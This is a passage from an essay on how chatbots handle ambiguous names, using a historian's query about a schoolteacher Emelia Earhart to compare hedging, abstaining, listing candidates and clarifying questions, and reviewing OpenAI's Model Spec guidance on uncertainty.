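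Offering several meanings can also lead a model to invent one. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT what "PGGB" stands for, it reasonably replied that the letters could mean different things in different contexts, but then gave a made-up phrase as one of the most common meanings. A model therefore needs support for each meaning it lists.

A coarser answer works well when the doubt is about the fact rather than the person. For a question about a date, Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". But a coarser answer helps the historian little. Suppose "She trained as a teacher in Nebraska" is 97% likely to be true of the schoolteacher. The chance that it answers the historian's question is still only 0.6 × 0.97 ≈ 0.58, so with three points off for an error, its expected score is about −0.67. An answer vague enough to fit both women, such as "She studied in the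 United States", would be safe but nearly useless.

Describing the sources gives the historian something to check. The description addresses doubt about the person's identity only if it shows whom the source is about, as in "an obituary of the Emelia Earhart who ran the village library". Describing sources suits a chatbot that has searched for documents, because a model answering from its weights usually cannot identify where it learned something. A general notice that AI wrote the answer, like the one Jeffery Battle described on Bing's summary, neither gives the historian a source to check nor shows which person the answer is about.

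Abstaining is more useful when it is specific. If the model answers "I know of a schoolteacher named Emelia Earhart, but not where she studied," the historian knows to look for a better source. If it answers "I don't know which Emelia Earhart you mean," she knows to add a detail.

When the model knows nothing about the schoolteacher, it can name the person its answer describes and point out the difference in spelling: "The pilot Amelia Earhart attended Columbia University. I have no information about anyone called Emelia Earhart." The historian would see at once that the answer is about the wrong woman, while someone who had misspelled the pilot's name would get the right answer. The reply "She attended Columbia University" would hide the substitution. Current models can probably give the fuller answer, since those that Wang and Song tested matched most slightly altered names to the right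 celebrity when asked about a resemblance.

### Usefulness and time

One objection is that a model that hedges about every obscure person would be useless to the people who most need help, since anyone can look up the pilot. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment did lose some correct answers, lowering Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. Abstaining whenever a subject is obscure would lose many more.

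But under this threshold, a chatbot need not hedge about everyone obscure. With 90% confidence in the fact and t = 0.75, a plain answer is worthwhile once the chance of having the right person exceeds 0.75/0.9, or about 83%. If the historian had written "the Nebraska schoolteacher Emelia Earhart", the chatbot could have answered without hedging. When a name is ambiguous, the conditional answer still gives the fact and adds only a few words. Even under the stricter scoring, it beats a plain answer by 0.4 times the penalty for an error, so it never scores worse.

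The right threshold also depends on the harm an error could do. Naming the wrong college in a casual chat does little harm, so a threshold of 0.5 may be enough. Falsely reporting a criminal conviction can do serious harm, as Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert showed. For such a claim, t = 0.9 would be a modest standard, and even then the conditional answer about a fact held with 90% confidence only breaks even.

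The other objection is that clarifying questions waste time. Suppose we subtract 0.1 points for the time an extra exchange takes the historian. Asking is then worth 0.66 and listing both women is worth 0.76, so listing is better when there are two candidates and the answer is one line. Asking makes more sense when there are many candidates, when the answer is long, or when the system is about to act on its guess, for instance by sending a letter to one of them. A system that writes the summary at the top of a search page can't wait for a reply, so it has to list the candidates or state whom it describes.

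### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes its intended behaviour for its models in the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. The guidance now follows five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what people intend. If the historian had spent the past hour asking about Nebraska schools, that would be a reason to raise the 60% estimate.

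In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. In his summary, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can when a question is ambiguous, and seek clarification as needed. For the historian, that would mean listing both women or asking which one she means.

Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated 27 October 2025, a model that lacks confidence should use a tool to find more information, hedge, or explain that it cannot give a confident answer. It should leave out doubtful details that are not essential, and use round numbers or ranges for quantities it is unsure of. If the historian asked for a biography without mentioning a college, the chatbot could therefore omit Kearney. It would have to search, hedge or decline if the historian asked only about the college.

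That version also warns against too much hedging. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and the approved reply describes what reports suggest and adds that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI counts a reply as a violation if it says only that the reason is hard to know and everything is speculation. By the same standard, "It is hard to be sure where she studied" would be a poor answer to the historian if the chatbot had the obituary.

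Clarifying questions were only for live conversations. Under the October 2025 version, when a program will read the output, the model should produce exactly the format requested and proceed even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. That is reasonable for web forms but risky for names. A company that asks a model for one college for each person on a list would get "Columbia" beside Emelia Earhart with no sign of doubt. Adding a field that identifies the person the answer describes, with an occupation and year of birth, would let someone catch the error.

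These instructions describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidance, using each developer's own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own test suite for the Spec, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how well models follow it.
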